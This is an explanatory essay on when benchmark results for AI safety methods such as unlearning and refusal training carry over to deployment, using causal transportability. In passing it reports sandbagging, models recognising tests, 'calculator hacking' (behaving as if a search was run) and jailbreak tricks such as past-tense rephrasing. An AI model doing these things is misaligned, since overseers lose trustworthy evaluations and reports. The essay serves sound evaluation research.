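# When a safety method that works on a benchmark can be trusted in deployment

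## Background: safety methods, benchmarks and the problem of carrying results over

A safety method is a change that developers make to an AI model or its surroundings to reduce harmful behaviour. Developers usually compare these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, but a method that does better on a benchmark can do worse once conditions change. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of keeping knowledge about biological threats out of a language model, removing the relevant texts from its training data and suppressing the knowledge after training. Removal held up better when they trained the finished models further on such texts, but suppression held up better when they gave the models a passage containing the answer.

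Both results are sound. An attacker who can download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can train it further. A user of a chatbot with web search can give it almost any text to read. Which method is better therefore depends on how the model will be deployed, and a developer often has no test results from those conditions. The developer has results from the *benchmark setting*, the simplified conditions of the test, but must choose a method for the *deployment setting*, the realistic conditions in which it has to work. A *ranking reversal* occurs when method A beats method B in one setting and loses to it in another.

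### Three families of method

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. They then adjust it on smaller amounts of chosen material, which is called fine-tuning. Unlearning, refusal training and robustness training for language models mostly happen during fine-tuning.

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer reveals, chosen knowledge. A common technique is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes RMU as the usual baseline in tests of tampering. For texts on the unwanted subject, RMU pushes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, towards a random vector. For other texts, it keeps the activations where they were. Circuit breaking, the suppression method that O'Brien and colleagues tested,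 instead turns the activations for harmful texts at right angles to their original direction. Researchers score the result on a *forget set* of questions the model should now fail and a *retain set* of questions it should still answer. In biology, the forget set is often WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, can serve as the retain set once testers remove the overlapping biology questions. The ideal result is 25% on WMDP-Bio, the rate of blind guessing among four options, with no drop on MMLU.

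*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them but learns not to give it out. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a bomb recipe, refusals become more common. Testers then send the model a list of harmful requests and count the ones it answers. They may also disguise the requests with jailbreaks, tricks such as writing in Morse code or splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps. A fair test also includes harmless requests, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

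*Robustness training* is meant to keep a model's behaviour steady when its inputs change, whether by accident or through an attack. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. For image classifiers, the attack is typically a small change to the pixels, and the score is the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly. For language models, the usual score is the attack success rate. Bengio and colleagues show developers' figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The proportion of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but stayed relatively high. A falling rate shows improvement against the attacks that testers knew of, but developers need specific examples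 of a failure to train against it, and attackers keep finding new attacks.

### Internal, construct and external validity

The vocabulary for asking whether a result carries over comes from research on education and social policy. The psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957, and in 1963 Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, judged 16 experimental designs by both standards. Construct validity became a separate category in 1979. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, widened the definitions of construct and external validity and kept a fourth, statistical kind, which concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together at all. The terms have since reached AI policy. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability,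 and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that internal, construct and external validity all appear in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary playbook on AI risk.

Shadish and colleagues treat validity as a property of inferences, not of methods or tests, so a benchmark is neither valid nor invalid in itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the testers measured.

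Internal validity is whether the method caused the change that the experimenters saw. O'Brien and colleagues had unusually good grounds for concluding that it did. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using the same architecture and the same total of 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied the filtering. A comparison between one company's filtered model and another's unfiltered one would have been harder to interpret, because the models would also have differed in size, data and later training. The match was not perfect, because the researchers repeated a little of the filtered data to reach the same total, but this repetition can hardly explain why performance fell on hazardous biology and not on general knowledge.

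A safety benchmark has construct validity if its score measures the harm that matters. On WMDP-Bio, the same team found that always picking the longest answer yields 46%, nearly twice the rate of blind guessing, so a model can score well while knowing little biology. They made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, and the other hides the list of options and measures how probable the model finds each answer separately. Before any attack on the models, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version and filtering did slightly better on the version without listed options, so the question format changed which method ranked first. Both versions also test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, rather than the ability to build a weapon. Evaluations of refusal training have a similar weakness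 when testers count refusal messages, a *surrogate outcome* that is easy to measure, instead of measuring the harm that a reply would do.

Campbell and Stanley defined external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect extends to. The swap between removal and suppression is a failure to extend across settings. A finding can also fail to extend from one version of a treatment to another. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, during pretraining. In their largest models, of about one billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much further training to recover the knowledge as after filtering alone. Adding RMU to a filtered model after pretraining raised the requirement by only about half, so a conclusion about suppression based on RMU would mislead anyone who suppresses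 knowledge during pretraining.

Sometimes an effect carries over in direction but not in size. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering training data made models more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also found filtering more robust than RMU. But in their 1.8-billion-parameter models, the factor was 1.5 when they filtered whole documents and reached 13 only when they removed individual tokens. The two teams measured resistance differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

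Definitions of external validity differ in how much must stay the same between an experiment and the real setting. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) quotes a strict definition from the economist Charles Manski (2007), which requires the treated group in the experiment to have the same distribution of outcomes as an actual programme would produce. Shadish and colleagues require only that the relationship between cause and effect hold. Suppose that refusal training cuts harmful replies from 20% of requests to 10% on a benchmark, and from 4% to 2% among real users. By Manski's definition the experiment lacks external validity, because the rate of harmful replies after training is 10% on the benchmark but 2% among real users. By the looser definition, the answer depends on the claim. The claim that the method halves harmful replies holds in both settings, but the claim that it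 prevents ten harmful replies per hundred requests fails among real users, where it prevents two.

Campbell and Stanley distinguished internal validity, whether a treatment caused the observed effect, from external validity, whether the effect holds in other settings. They warned that features of an experiment that strengthen one may weaken the other. A benchmark with fixed questions, a single exchange and no tools makes it easy to see what a safety method did, but real use often involves varied questions, several exchanges and tools.

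### The evaluation gap

Using evidence up to the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues find that a system's performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They call this the "evaluation gap" and attribute it to several weaknesses in testing.

Some problems with benchmarks concern construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Models can use shortcuts to reach the right answer on multiple-choice questions, and developers often do not disclose whether the test questions were in a model's training data. In experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than they do elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

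Benchmark scores can also fail to predict how a model behaves in deployment. Bengio and colleagues describe two studies of this problem. In one, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. This study is the more informative of the two, because someone choosing between the models by benchmark score would have seen little difference. The other study followed medical models with strong benchmark scores through more than 300,000 real interactions and found replies that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous. Their summary gives no rate for such replies, so it is unclear how much the benchmarks missed.

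Testers also cannot foresee every use. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around safety fine-tuning, and few people would have thought to call such a small change a new setting.

Tests tend to overstate what a model can do, but the worry for safety is that they understate its risks. In one case, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. On safety, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. Campbell and Stanley described a similar problem in classroom research, which they called "reactive effects of experimental arrangements". People may respond to being in an experiment, so that the result does not extend to people outside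 it.

### Threats and permitting assumptions

That item comes from a list of twelve threats to validity, four of which concern external validity. Campbell and Stanley thought the question of external validity, like the problem of induction, was "never completely answerable", and much of the later literature has only listed things that might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim object that researchers list these threats, which are reasons a result might fail elsewhere, but rarely state a "licensing assumption", a condition under which the result would carry over.

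They offer three explanations for why researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". First, citing a threat looks prudent, whereas searching for a permitting assumption risks looking like an endorsement of it. Second, an explicit assumption draws criticism because readers can immediately think of ways it might be false. Third, a threat can be stated in plain English, but an assumption needs a formal language for defining environments and the differences between them.

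Refusal training illustrates the difference between a threat and an assumption. One threat is that real users may phrase their requests differently, which applies to practically every benchmark. An assumption would be that, among requests in the same language and on the same topic, the model refuses as often in deployment as on the benchmark. It includes language because safeguards sometimes fail on prompts in languages that are rare in the training data. The assumption may be false, but a tester can check it by sampling real requests. If it holds and the benchmark covers users' languages and topics, the benchmark results support a specific prediction about refusals in deployment.

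The complaint is a little hard on lists of threats, which can do more than show that a researcher is cautious. Shadish and colleagues ask three questions about each threat: how it would operate in the case at hand, whether it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it works in the direction that would explain the observed result. When two safety methods are being compared, the third question becomes whether the threat would hurt the leading method more than its rival, since a change of setting that damages both equally doesn't change their ranking. Still, a developer who has dismissed every threat on a list is assuming, usually without writing it down, that the list was complete.

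Other fields have the same habit. *Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population* (2024) describes neglect of external validity across many fields and partly attributes it to a framework in which researchers estimate an effect as an abstract quantity, as if it were the same everywhere, instead of predicting it for a particular population.

Some AI safety researchers try to prove mathematically that a model meets certain safety conditions. As Bengio and colleagues note, these proofs explicitly assume that the testing context matches the deployment context. That assumption is very strong, and unrealistic for most systems. Pearl and Bareinboim look for weaker assumptions that would still let results transfer. They accept that nothing transfers to an environment that differs arbitrarily from the one studied. For more limited differences, they use selection diagrams, which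 are causal graphs that mark which mechanisms may differ between two settings. With these they work out which differences an analyst can correct for and which rule out any transfer.

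## Stating the claim and mapping the differences between settings

Before drawing a selection diagram, a developer has to state the claim that should hold in deployment. "Refusal training works" is too vague because it leaves out which harm the training reduces and under what conditions. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write a causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions. Such a claim can be wrong about the cause, the effect, the conditions, or the causal link itself.

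Their example is an imaginary experiment on jury service. A lab sends reminder postcards to people with a jury summons in Riverside County, California, and a random half of the cards threaten fines or prison. Turnout is 10% higher with the threat, so the lab concludes that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. It may have the cause wrong, if people responded to the threatening card because its text was longer. It may have the link wrong, if more of the people who already planned to attend happened to get the threat. It may have the effect wrong, if the court counted excused absences as attendance. It may have the conditions wrong, because the same card has no effect in the richer county next door.

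A claim about refusal training can fail in the same ways. The developers may also have rewritten the model's standing instructions, the grader may have counted evasive answers as safe, or the result may hold only for requests in English.

The wording of the claim also determines whether a problem is one of internal or external validity. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the number of tokens an agent may use. If the claim is about what the agent is capable of, a tight limit distorts the measurement, which is a problem of internal validity. If the claim is only about that agent under that limit, the limit does not distort the measurement, but external validity still depends on whether users will impose the same limit.

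### Four kinds of claim

A claim about a safety method can concern a level of harm, the size of an effect, its sign, or a ranking of methods, and each kind of claim informs a different decision.

| Claim | Example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Level | With refusal training, fewer than 1% of requests lead to harm | Whether to release the model |
| Effect size | Refusal training prevents two harmful replies per hundred requests | Whether the method is worth its cost, such as refusals of harmless requests |
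| Sign | Refusal training reduces harm at all | Whether to use the method in the first place |
| Ranking | Method A leaves less harm than method B | Which method to choose |

Some of these claims can carry over while others fail. Suppose that on a benchmark 10% of replies are harmful with no safety method, 4% with method A and 6% with method B. In deployment the figures are 3%, 2% and 0.8%. Both methods still help, so the sign of the effect carries over. But A's effect shrinks from six percentage points to one, and the ranking reverses. A developer who chose A for its benchmark score would exceed a 1% limit that B meets. The ranking can also carry over when the sign changes. If the deployment figures were 3%, 4% and 5%, A would still beat B, although both would increase the share of harmful replies.

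Level claims are the most demanding because they depend on everything that affects harm in deployment, including how much harm there would be without the method. They also need large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists a sample large enough to tell a real difference from noise among its minimum requirements. To rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 randomly chosen requests with no harmful results, and the conclusion covers only the kind of requests in the sample.

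Rankings often carry over to a new setting better than scores do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews the evidence on ImageNet, a benchmark for image classifiers. A model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate on other collections of images, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere. Rankings also hold up better than scores when only the judge changes. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientists' real requests, three AI judges put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they disagreed about how good the runs were: two of the nine models reached a score of 8 with two of the judges, and none did with the third.

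A safety ranking of the candidate models is enough for some buyers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a Norwegian public agency that wants to pilot a language model for guidance on public services. There may be no suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian, but the agency mainly needs to know which candidate is safer for its own use.

Safety rankings are less dependable when the models are close in safety. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scorer from each, then ranked 13 open models under the different combinations. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but those in the middle moved, and one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine positions. A developer choosing between two serious candidates is probably comparing models in that middle group.

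*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which claims carry over more easily to deployment, because the OpenAI researchers checked their forecasts against real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and repeated the count on real conversations after release. When a misbehaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

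The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. With a release limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast but exceeded the limit in deployment. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall, so the simulation was useful mainly for behaviours whose rates changed.

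### Carrying over only the sign

When there is too little evidence to predict the size of an effect, it may still be possible to predict its sign. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, treat these as separate tasks. For predicting the sign, they recommend that researchers deliberately vary the outcomes, populations, contexts or versions of the treatment in their experiments. Researchers must also make a "range assumption", that the effect in the target setting lies between the smallest and largest effects in the experiments. Under this assumption, if every effect in the experiments is positive, the target effect must be positive too.

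A developer might test refusal training in short chats, in long conversations and in an agent with tools. If it reduces harm in all three settings, and its effect in deployment falls within the range of the effects measured there, then it also reduces harm in deployment. The assumption about the range fails if deployment is harder than any of the tests, for instance because attackers are more skilled. Egami and Hartman respond that any conclusion outside the range rests on extrapolation.

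Requiring a clear result in every variation can be too strict, so they also offer a test of whether the effect is positive in at least a given number of variations. The test starts with a p-value for each variation, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the method had no benefit there. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of variations, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. With three variations and p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, the adjusted values are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08. At the usual 5% threshold, the first value is evidence of a benefit in at least one variation, but the second is too high to be evidence of a benefit in at least two, even though two of the original p-values were below 0.05.

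A benefit in most variations is weaker support than it may appear, because deployment could resemble the one variation in which the method failed, and the range assumption does not rule that out. Agreement about the sign of the effect also does not support a claim about its size. Slough and Tyson (2025) show that comparing the signs of findings and comparing their magnitudes test different concepts of external validity.

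A developer can calculate a range as a middle option between predicting a number and predicting only a sign. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, try to predict the effect of small loans on household revenue in Bosnia from experiments in six other countries. Their model for Bosnia has nine terms describing the lending environment, such as interest rates and loan sizes, but six countries allow only five independent comparisons. Studying more households in the same countries would not add any comparisons. The researchers therefore add assumptions one at a time, such as a cap on how much any one feature can matter, and report the range of effects that remains possible.

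The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Suppose that refusal training prevents six harmful replies per hundred requests in short chats without tools, but only two in long conversations with tools. The planned product has tools but short chats. If the effects of tools and length add up, together they reduce the benefit by four replies per hundred, but the tests do not show how much each contributes. If neither feature helps the method, it prevents between two and six harmful replies per hundred requests in the product. If either feature could help or hurt, by at most eight replies per hundred, the range is minus two to ten, so the training could even increase harmful replies. Ten thousand more requests in the same two settings would not narrow either range, but one test of short chats with tools would measure the effect directly.

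### Describing the two settings

Once the claim is fixed, the developer needs a full description of both settings. Social scientists have long described studies by their units, treatments, outcomes and settings. In a review article also called *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) add mechanisms and time, and call the full list M-STOUT. (The M stands for mechanisms here, but for the safety method elsewhere in this section.) For an imaginary refusal-trained model, the description might look like this.

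| Dimension | Benchmark setting | Deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | The model recognises a harmful request and declines it | The model must also notice harm spread over several innocent-looking steps |
| Settings | One exchange, no tools | Long conversations, with web search and access to files |
| Treatments | Refusal training alone | The same training, followed by fine-tuning for programming and compression of the weights |
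| Outcomes | An AI grader's verdict on the reply | Harm to a person |
| Units | 400 requests in English, written by researchers | Requests from all users, in many languages |
| Time | The month before release | The year after release, as new jailbreaks spread |

The entry in the units row depends on the claim. The benchmark contains 400 requests, which are the units for a claim about this one model, but it tests only one model, so it provides a single unit for a claim that refusal training works on language models in general. In trials of how AI tools affect their users, the units are people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from participants who know AI well, using one version of a model, may not hold for novices or for the next version.

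Checking the rows one at a time can miss failures that occur only when differences combine. Findley and colleagues give the example of a survey experiment on foreign aid and social trust. Its result might hold in a later year, or with a different measure of trust, but fail when both change. Similarly, refusal training might still work when web search is added, and against new jailbreaks, but fail against new jailbreaks hidden in web pages.

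The table also helps when combining several studies into one argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported findings need not together support a third. One study may show that a model answers legal questions correctly, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a firm's AI-written memos. If the second study used a different model or a different kind of document, the two together do not show that the firm's clients are safe. Using a phrase such as "legal reasoning" for both studies can hide the mismatch. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised that the way their legal research tools were built kept them free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources). A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Filling in the table for each study and comparing the rows makes such mismatches easier to find.

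### Structural causal models

To work out how each difference in the table would affect the result, the developer also needs a causal model. Pearl and Bareinboim use structural causal models, in which a function, called a mechanism, sets the value of each variable from its direct causes and some unmeasured background factors, written U. Their examples come mainly from health, so the following model of a safety method is an illustration.

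It has six variables. M is the safety method, with M = 1 for a model that has it and M = 0 for one that does not. Z is the kind of request, A is the pressure that users or attackers put on the model, W is the model's intermediate response, Y is harm and L is the score that the grader records. The tester chooses M, and five functions set the rest:

- Z = f_Z(U_Z). The kind of request depends only on background factors, such as who uses the product.
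- A = f_A(Z, U_A). People push harder for some kinds of request than for others.
- W = f_W(M, Z, A, U_W). The response depends on the method, the request and the pressure, with some randomness.
- Y = f_Y(W, Z, A, U_Y). Harm depends on the response, on what it was about and on how determined the user is to act on it.
- L = f_L(W, Z, U_L). The grader sees the request and the response.

The developer turns the functions into a diagram by drawing an arrow to each variable from every variable in its function. Each missing arrow is an assumption. No arrow runs from M to Y, so the method can change harm only by changing the response. No arrow runs from Y to L either, because the grader gets no information about whether anyone was harmed.

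The do-operator represents an intervention, so do(M = 1) means replacing whatever normally determines M with the constant 1 and leaving every other function alone. This differs from looking at cases where M happened to be 1. Imagine that a company uses refusal training only for suspicious accounts, which send 10% of requests. The training cuts harm from 6% of requests to 3% for these accounts, and would cut it from 1% to 0.5% for all others. In the company's logs, harm occurs in 3% of requests with refusal training and 1% without, so the method looks dangerous. But harm would occur in only 0.75% of requests under do(M = 1), where every account gets the training, compared with 1.5% under do(M = 0), where none does.

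With this notation, the four kinds of claim become precise. P stands for probabilities in the benchmark setting and P* for probabilities in deployment.

- Level: P*(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) is below 0.01.
- Effect size: P*(Y = 1 | do(M = 0)) − P*(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) equals some stated number.
- Sign: that difference is greater than zero.
- Ranking: P*(Y = 1 | do(M = a)) is smaller than P*(Y = 1 | do(M = b)), where a and b are two methods.

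A benchmark gives P(L = 1 | do(M = 1)), where L = 1 means that the grader marked the reply as harmful. Unlike the level claim, this expression has no star, which raises the problem of external validity, and it uses L instead of Y, which raises the problem of a surrogate outcome.

The diagram also shows which variables carry information about which others. A path is any series of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the path runs through a variable in the set and at least one of the path's arrows points out of that variable. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows point into the same variable and neither that variable nor anything it affects is in the set. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent once the set is fixed. For example, holding W, Z and A fixed blocks every path from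 M to Y, so someone who knows the request, the pressure and the response learns nothing more about harm from hearing which method the developer used.

In the head-to-head case, the arrows from M and A meet at W, so the method and the pressure are unrelated across all conversations. They become related when an analyst looks only at conversations with harmful replies. Refusal-trained models take more pressure to produce a harmful reply, so their failures more often involve heavy pressure. An analyst who studied only the failures could wrongly conclude that refusal training attracts attackers.

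### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram adds the differences between the two settings to the causal diagram. In Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, the analyst starts with the causal diagram that both settings share and, for each variable whose function or background factors might differ between them, adds a difference node, written S, with an arrow pointing at that variable. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), a lecture, gave an earlier version that called for a node wherever a discrepancy exists. Changing "exists" to "might exist" makes doubt a sufficient reason to add a node, while leaving one out requires a reason to think that the mechanism is the same.

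Leaving a node off a variable therefore assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. An analyst cannot avoid such assumptions by adding a node to every variable, because the diagram would then represent two settings with no known mechanism in common, and nothing learned in one would apply to the other.

A node marks a change in a mechanism, not a change in how often something happens. If deployment has more requests about weapons than the benchmark, the model may refuse more often overall. This calls for a node at Z but not at W, as long as the model still responds the same way to the same request under the same pressure.

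Several differences between benchmarks and deployment recur. The most familiar is the mix of requests, which puts a node at Z, but it is not always the most important. Williams and colleagues measured its influence by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in two sets of old conversations, its own and those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Any gap between the two sets of new replies was due to the mix of conversations. Any gap between GPT-5.4's new replies in its own conversations and its real replies was due to the artificial environment, which caused most of the largest errors. If the environment had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

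In long conversations, the mix of requests is harder to treat as a given. Mukundan and colleagues note that what users write may depend on the model's earlier responses and on the design of the interface. A refusal may lead a user to rephrase, give up or change the subject, so the method can affect later requests. The diagram then needs separate variables for each turn, with an arrow from the first response to the second request.

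Moving from chat to tool use puts a node at W, since the model now responds to search results and files as well as to the user. It may also put one at Y, because an agent that can delete files or send messages can do damage without anyone acting on its words. Developers can sometimes remove such a difference by making the test more realistic. When OpenAI's researchers replayed programming tasks with simulated tools, an AI judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence of realism, although a better judge might still find differences.

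Changes to the model itself also belong at W. They include using a larger model, further fine-tuning by a customer, and compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. If someone applies O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of filtering with suppression to a much larger model and leaves out the node at W, they are assuming that size doesn't affect how the methods work.

A usually needs a node because real attackers may apply more pressure, or different kinds of pressure, than testers do. If attackers also adapt to the defence, the deployment diagram needs a new arrow from M to A. Pearl and Bareinboim allow for such arrows by starting from the diagram of the target setting. Evaluation awareness belongs at W, since a model that recognises a test may respond differently to the same request.

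The scorer determines L, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment isolates this mechanism unusually well because they generated each reply once and gave the same reply to all five scorers. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of replies as unsafe, while the other four marked between 12% and 45%. Two teams could therefore report unsafe rates of 12% and 45% for identical behaviour. Changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive.

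Developers can easily overlook the step from response to harm, which belongs at Y. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a medical study in which language models identified the right condition in 95% of cases written by doctors, while patients who consulted the models did so in 34%. The paper attributes 12 points of the gap to how patients described their symptoms, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation and 30 to what patients did with the answers. The largest part arose after the model responded, so testing its answers more thoroughly would not have revealed it. In safety, tests of a model's answers could instead overstate the harm, if many people who obtain dangerous instructions are unable to follow them.

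### Why data alone cannot place the nodes

Placing the nodes by comparing data from the two settings can fail, as Pearl and Bareinboim show with a pair of examples. In the first, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. Age influences how people respond to the treatment, so the researchers should average the effects for the age groups, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. This weighted average is a simple transport formula.

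In the second example, the researchers have no data on age, but they have a measure of language skill, which varies with age and has no influence on the treatment or the outcome. The two cities differ in language skill. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age and both cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting, but language skill is an imperfect substitute for age because people with the same skill may differ in age between the cities.

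The recorded data can be the same whether the third variable is a cause of the outcome, like age, or only a sign of a cause, like language skill. The two cases differ in their mechanisms, which researchers have to learn about from a source other than the data.

The same ambiguity can decide whether a model is released. Suppose that in a pilot of a refusal-trained model, 20% of requests come from paying accounts. Harm follows 6% of requests from paying accounts and 2% from free ones, or 2.8% overall. After launch, the developer expects half of all requests to come from paying accounts. If paying contributes to harm, for instance because paid accounts allow longer conversations and so more attempts to get past refusals, the developer should reweight the pilot's results, and the forecast rises to 4%. But paying may have no effect on harm, and expert users, who are better at getting past refusals,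 may simply be more likely to pay. In that case, if the share of paying accounts rises only because of a price cut and the mix of experts and novices stays the same, the forecast remains 2.8%. With a release limit of 3%, the developer could launch the model only if the second explanation were correct. Running a larger pilot that recorded only payment and harm would not show which explanation was correct. The developer would have to record users' expertise, or vary the length of conversations at random and see whether harm changed.

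## Deciding whether the result transports and computing it

After adding the difference nodes, the developer can work out whether the benchmark result settles the claim about deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect *transportable* if experiments in the benchmark setting, combined with passive observations from both settings, determine its value in deployment. The value must be the same in every causal model that fits the selection diagram and the data, so the developer does not need to know the model's functions. The developer can try several tests for transportability, starting with the simplest and stopping at the first that succeeds. The applications to safety methods are again illustrations.

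### Direct and trivial transport

An effect is *directly transportable* if it is the same in both settings, so that P*(y | do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), where y and m are values of Y and M. To check this, the developer deletes every arrow pointing at M, because in an experiment the tester sets M and nothing else influences it. If holding M fixed then blocks every path from a difference node to Y, the benchmark result applies to deployment unchanged.

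In the six-variable model of refusal training, a difference node at M passes the test because the deletion removes its arrow. If the testers assigned the method themselves, it doesn't matter who normally gets it. A node at L also passes, because the grader's verdict has no influence on harm, but the benchmark must then have measured harm itself, not only the verdict.

Many moves from a benchmark to a product probably fail this test. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's chat interface with OpenAI's API, which most evaluations use. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the chat interface or the API did better. This shows that a comparison can reverse within a single family of models, although the result concerns accuracy and not a safety method.

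An effect is *trivially transportable* if the developer can estimate it from deployment observations alone. Suppose a company has already given a refusal-trained model to every account whose number ends in 7. Because the last digit is unrelated to how an account is used, P*(y | do(m)) = P*(y | m), and the company can estimate the effect by comparing harm in those accounts with harm in the rest. This works even with a difference node at Y, because the estimate uses no benchmark data. It would not work for the company that used refusal training only on suspicious accounts, because there are no suspicious accounts without the training to compare against. It also requires deploying the method first, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the method at all.

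### Reweighting by the deployment mix

If neither test succeeds, the developer looks for variables that account for the difference between the settings. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables *S-admissible* if holding M and the set fixed blocks every path from a difference node to Y once the arrows into M are removed. Their Theorem 2 states that the effect at each value of such a set is the same in both settings. For example, if the only difference node points at Z, the kind of request, every path from that node to harm runs through Z, and fixing Z blocks them all. The benchmark and the product may receive different mixtures of requests, but the harm rate for any one kind of request is the same in both.

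Their Corollary 1 gives the overall effect when the developer has recorded Z and the method does not influence it:

P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_z P(y | do(m), z) P*(z)

The symbol Σ_z means that the developer multiplies the two terms for each kind of request and adds up the results. The formula follows in three steps:

1. The overall rate is an average over kinds of request: P*(y | do(m)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(m), z) P*(z | do(m)).
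2. The method does not change the mix of requests, so P*(z | do(m)) = P*(z).
3. Z is S-admissible, so P*(y | do(m), z) = P(y | do(m), z).

Demographers have reweighted averages this way for about a century and call it standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim added the conditions under which it is valid. The second step fails, for instance, if a refusal leads users to ask for something else.

For the six-variable model, the position of the difference node determines what the developer has to measure.

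| Where the settings may differ | Variables to hold fixed | What to measure in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| M (who gets the method) or L (the grader) | None | Nothing |
| Z (the kind of request) | Z | The share of each kind of request |
| Z and A (the request and the pressure) | Z and A | The share of each combination |
| W (the model's response) | Z, A and W | How the model responds to each combination |
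| Y (the step from response to harm) | No set works | Harm itself |

### A reversal between chat and agent tasks

Suppose that a developer has tested two safety methods on chats and on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools to carry out work. Method A fails on 2% of chats and 40% of agent tasks. Method B fails on 6% of chats and 12% of agent tasks. If p is the share of agent tasks in deployment, the formula gives these overall failure rates:

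- A: 2% × (1 − p) + 40% × p
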